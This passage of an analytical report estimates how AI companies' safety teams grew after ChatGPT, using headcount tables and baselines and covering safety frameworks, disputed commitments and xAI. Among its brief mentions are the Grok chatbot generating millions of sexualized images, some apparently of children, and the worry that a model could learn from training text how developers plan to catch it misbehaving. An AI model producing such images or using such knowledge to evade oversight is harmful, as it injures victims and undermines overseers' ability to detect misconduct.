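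Google DeepMind is the best case for a calculation because its team leaders gave growth rates of 39 percent for 2023 and 37 percent for 2024 up to August. Shah put the team at 30 to 50 people in August 2024. Dividing that range by 1.37 gives the team's size at the end of 2023, and dividing again by 1.39 gives its size at the end of 2022.

| Case | August 2024 | End of 2023 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
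| Low | 30 | 22 | 16 |
| Middle | 40 | 29 | 21 |
| High | 50 | 36 | 26 |

The 2022 outside count of the field somewhat supports the middle case. It estimated that DeepMind had 20 technical safety researchers, though with a range of 5 to 60.

The researcher who made that count estimated in 2025 that the number of technical safety researchers in the whole field had grown by 21 percent a year. At that baseline rate, the team's 21 people at the end of 2022 would have become about 29 by mid-August 2024 (21 × 1.21^1.63). The team had about 40, so 11 of the 19 people it added were growth above the baseline. In all three cases, the team ended up about 40 percent larger than the baseline.

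But 21 percent is a weak guide to how fast DeepMind's team would have grown without the surge. The researcher fitted the curve to the years 2010 to 2025, so it includes the surge that a baseline should exclude. Since the model assumes constant headcounts, the rate measures how quickly people founded new organizations, not how quickly an existing team hired. The table applies other defensible rates to the middle case.

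| Baseline | Yearly growth | Expected size, August 2024 | Growth above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring at all | 0% | 21 | 19 |
| Whole field, fitted to 2025 | 21% | 29 | 11 |
| Whole field, fitted to 2022 | 28% | 31 | 9 |
| Researchers who make models more capable, by one reader's estimate | 30–40% | 32–36 | 4–8 |
| DeepMind's own team since 2016, if it had 3 members then | 38% | 36 | 4 |

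The last row comes closest to a company-specific plan, but it depends on a single figure, DeepMind's safety headcount in 2016. DeepMind had at least three safety researchers that year. If it had six, the team's growth rate before the surge was 23 percent, the baseline falls back to 29 people, and the apparent effect of the surge rises from 4 people to 11. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and nothing on record shows which baseline is right.

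The pace within the period is more certain. In the middle case, the team added about 8 people in the twelve months of 2023 and about 11 in less than eight months of 2024, so monthly hiring roughly doubled. A steady growth rate cannot explain that change, but hiring delays or the work needed for Gemini could.

Later evidence suggests that Google's products drove demand for safety staff. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that over the previous year or two his team had come to need more people to build known safety methods into Google's systems, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. That need would have grown with Gemini regardless of public concern about extinction. By then Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the summary published with the interview.

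### A projection made before the surge

The closest thing to a baseline made in advance is the projection that came with the 2022 count of the field. The researcher fitted a curve to the estimated number of technical safety researchers since 2000 and extended it, which projected 484 FTEs for 2025. The 2025 count was 604, which is 120 (25 percent) higher.

The surge may explain little of the extra 120, because most of that gap disappears if the projection starts from a higher 2022 number. The curve passed through about 200 researchers in 2022, but the researcher's own list for that year added up to 277. Starting from 277 and growing at the same 28 percent a year gives 581 in 2025, only 23 below the count. Starting from 300, the rounded total that the researcher published, gives 629, which is more than the count.

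Organizations the researcher discovered late also inflate the gap. If the 2025 search found groups that already employed 50 people in 2022, the 2025 count would rise by 50 without anyone having been hired. Counting those people from the start would have raised the 2022 total to 327 and the projection to 686, well above 604. The researcher accepted that covering more organizations would raise the estimates, and readers of the 2025 edition then listed groups the search had missed.

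80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling problems such as AI risk, made a similar correction. On December 19, 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, it raised its estimate of the number of people working to reduce existential risk from AI, which had been 300. Its note, reproduced in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, described the change as an improved estimate "rather than a notable change in the number of researchers." Anyone who compared the two versions without reading the note would have seen what looked like rapid growth just as the surge began.

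The non-technical side of the field, which includes policy and advocacy, supports the attention explanation slightly better. The researcher's graph for it bends upwards around 2023 because new organizations were founded around then, and founding dates are easier to check than headcounts. The bend is modest, since a straight line still fits the whole period from 2010 to 2025 well.

### OpenAI's safety share

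OpenAI's total workforce is another baseline. If safety staff had grown at the same rate as the company, their share of employees would have stayed the same.

| Date | Safety staff counted | Total employees | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | About 30 alignment researchers | About 290 | 10% |
| July 2023 | About 20 on the Superalignment team | 375 to 770 | 3–5% |
| Late 2023 | About 30 working on AGI safety | 770 | 3.9% |
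| August to October 2024 | About 16 working on AGI safety | 1,700 | 0.9% |

The last two rows combine Kokotajlo's estimate of departures with company totals from The Obsolete Newsletter, and their dates match only loosely. Kokotajlo did not say exactly when there were 30 people, and his figure of 16 dates from August 2024, two months before the total of 1,700. Sixteen people would be 1.3 percent of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI employed in mid-2024.

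The definitions also match only loosely. The 2022 figure of 30 researchers probably included people improving current products, whom Kokotajlo left out, so part of the fall from 10 to 4 percent comes from a change in who was counted. The fall from about 4 to about 1 percent is more reliable because both figures use the same definition and come from the same source.

If OpenAI's AGI safety staff had grown at the same rate as the company, the 30 people would have become about 66 by October 2024, 50 more than the 16 who remained. The global affairs team, which dealt with governments, grew faster than the company. At the company's rate, its three people in early 2023 would have become about 10 by mid-2024, but it had 35, about 25 more.

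OpenAI's size is also a flawed baseline for what would have happened without ChatGPT, because ChatGPT both started the public alarm and caused the company to grow to 1,700 employees. The safety share is more useful as a measure of how much weight OpenAI gave to safety as it grew.

OpenAI has since grown much larger. It had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026). To keep the same share of its staff in AGI safety as in late 2023, OpenAI would have needed about 175 such staff in March and would need about 310 at 8,000 employees. In March, Glass.ai found 373 safety staff, including product safety staff, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined. Anthropic employed 119 of them, which leaves 254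 at the other three companies. OpenAI would have needed more than two-thirds of those to reach 175, so it probably fell well short, unless Glass.ai missed a large part of OpenAI's safety staff.

### Delays, new names and moves between companies

Some of the growth in 2023 came from earlier plans, because few people hired in response to the pause letter of March 2023 could have arrived before the summer. If the 8 people who joined DeepMind's team in 2023 arrived at an even pace, about 4 came in the first half of the year, most likely through decisions that managers made before the letter. Because of the same delay, some arrivals in 2024 probably resulted from hiring approved in late 2023.

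When a lab renames a team, existing staff can look like new hires. The Superalignment announcement added at most about 8 of that team's 20 members, since the rest seem to have come from OpenAI's previous alignment team.

Adding the three companies together cancels out moves between them. The 2022 count listed 20 technical safety researchers each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 15 at Anthropic. In 2025 the same researcher listed 30 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. Anthropic's total grew by 39 percent a year while OpenAI's fell, as one would expect if people were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Together the three grew from 55 to 85, or 16 percent a year, slower than the field as a whole. On these figures, the surge added no growth beyond a baseline of 21 percent a year.

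That result is probably too low. The researcher acknowledged that the 2025 figures for fast-growing companies might be underestimates, and Shah thought Anthropic had a substantially larger safety team than DeepMind. If Anthropic had 80 technical safety researchers in 2025, the three companies' safety teams would have grown by about 31 percent a year, which would reverse the conclusion.

The effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are harder to separate, because they raised revenue, public alarm and concern among the companies' own researchers at about the same time. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about existential and other risks, and asked what had changed their minds about safety. Shah said in a 2025 interview published by 80,000 Hours that all but one person named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. Open letters and hearings seem to have had little direct effect on these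 researchers. But the survey covered researchers, not the managers who approve budgets, and Shah did not say how many people answered it or when.

### Did outside pressure create jobs through the frameworks?

Outside pressure most plausibly created permanent jobs through the safety frameworks, since Amodei said that Anthropic's policy had forced four groups to hire. But the idea for such frameworks predates the surge. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to a Californian safety bill was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022." Under that plan, people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, obtain voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and use the results as a template for laws. Kokotajlo gave this account in 2024, after he had left in protest, but the plan he described closely resembles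 the later frameworks.

Governments had more influence on how the frameworks spread. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies including France's Mistral promised to write such policies. Mistral finished last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with a failing grade. A promise to governments was evidently not enough to make a company good at safety, though the index grades practices, not staff numbers.

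In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," PC Gamer reported. Five months later Anthropic was still advertising 32 jobs for people to prevent misuse of Claude. The hiring may no longer have depended on the pledge, because the company by then had legal duties and billions in revenue, either of which could have kept it going. The pledge may still have started the work in 2023.

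### The dispute over firm commitments

Shah opposes firm safety commitments made under public or political pressure because, he argued, research changes too quickly. He uses "commitment" to mean a company's public statement that it will take some future action and will not change its mind. Two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to add more alignment papers to the text that models learn from, so that the models could later help with alignment research. Many now want to remove such text, because a model might pick up the character of a malicious AI from it or learn how its developers plan to catch it misbehaving. A company that had promised to add the text would now have to break its promise or do something it considered harmful.

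Shah also thinks such promises do not hold. The first version of Anthropic's policy used the word "commit" freely. Later versions weakened much of that language, and Shah approved of the change. Google's first framework avoided the word, and he considers it a more accurate guide to what Google would do. Shah works for Google, so he has an interest in that comparison, but he made it before Anthropic published the third version of its policy, which mostly stopped using the term.

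Shah thinks a rule written in advance is too crude to stop clever people from getting around it, and a rule strict enough to stop them would burden companies more than they would accept. He would rather have outside experts spend a long time inside each company and report what they find. When Wiblin compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks, Shah said it was almost exactly the model he wanted.

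Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its binding rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because crossing a threshold would have required a commercially ruinous slowdown, as quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a policy that creates jobs for testers can also give their managers a reason to hope for reassuring results.

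Wiblin argued for commitments. A company can use them to protect itself from later temptation, and competitors can use them to coordinate. Outsiders who do not trust a company also need something more specific to campaign for than a general promise to do the right thing. He suggested a broader promise to give access to any outside auditor who met reasonable standards. Shah thought this was better but still saw risks, because an outside evaluator might protect information about biological or nuclear weapons less well than Google does.

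The newsletter writer Zvi was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He credited the company with announcing the change openly, but thought it had made trust and coordination harder, both among AI companies and with governments.

The dispute matters less for staffing than it first appears. Even if Shah is right that a commitment will not last, it can still lead to hiring. Anthropic, for example, hired people in 2023 to meet requirements that it later relaxed. Zvi's argument matters more for future hiring, because once outsiders expect companies to abandon their commitments, a new commitment is less likely to embarrass a company into hiring.

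### Meta and xAI

The most informative comparison would be with companies that received the same attention in 2023 but did not build similar safety teams. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the obvious candidates. If public alarm reliably led companies to hire safety staff, both should have similar teams.

There is too little data on Meta to use it here. The researcher who counted the field in 2022 removed Meta's entry for lack of information, so there is no figure from before the surge. Meta also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's staffing questions in 2024. Its rise from sixth to fourth place in the institute's summer 2026 index suggests that its practices improved, but this was three years after the surge, and the reasons can't be determined from the ranking.

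The evidence on xAI is much better. Musk founded the company in 2023, at the height of the public debate, and SpaceX has since bought it and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence (iXBT, *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали*, 2026). *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people familiar with xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, who said it had only two or three people for most of 2025. The investigation reports that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The figure for xAI is credible because the company's own figure that July was only four full-time equivalents.

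Several people have blamed xAI's leaders. One former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI over his dismissal in September 2025, which he says came shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Three senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior announced their departures in December 2025, and Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026).

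xAI started to recruit safety staff in earnest only after a scandal of its own. Its chatbot, Grok, produced an estimated 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, 2025, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children, by the estimate of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. The company then advertised several safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children.

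Three years of general concern about AI had left xAI with almost no safety staff, but a specific scandal that drew in regulators did lead to hiring. This sequence weakens the simplest version of the attention explanation. It also weakens the idea that a consumer product needs safety staff to sell, because Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19, in the middle of the scandal, than in the same period of December. The pressure to hire safety staff came from the investigations and the public outcry, and customers seem to have added little to it.

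The contrast between xAI and both Anthropic and DeepMind supports the explanation that safety teams grew because of earlier plans. Anthropic and DeepMind had founders or early employees who worried about catastrophic AI risk, and both employed safety researchers before the public took an interest, whereas xAI's founder, Elon Musk, reportedly saw safety measures as an obstacle. But one company can't prove this. xAI did not exist before 2023, so there is no earlier trend to compare its growth with, and Musk has unusually strong influence over it. The new jobs at xAI had not restored its reputation by the summer of 2026, when it fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's index and received a failing grade.
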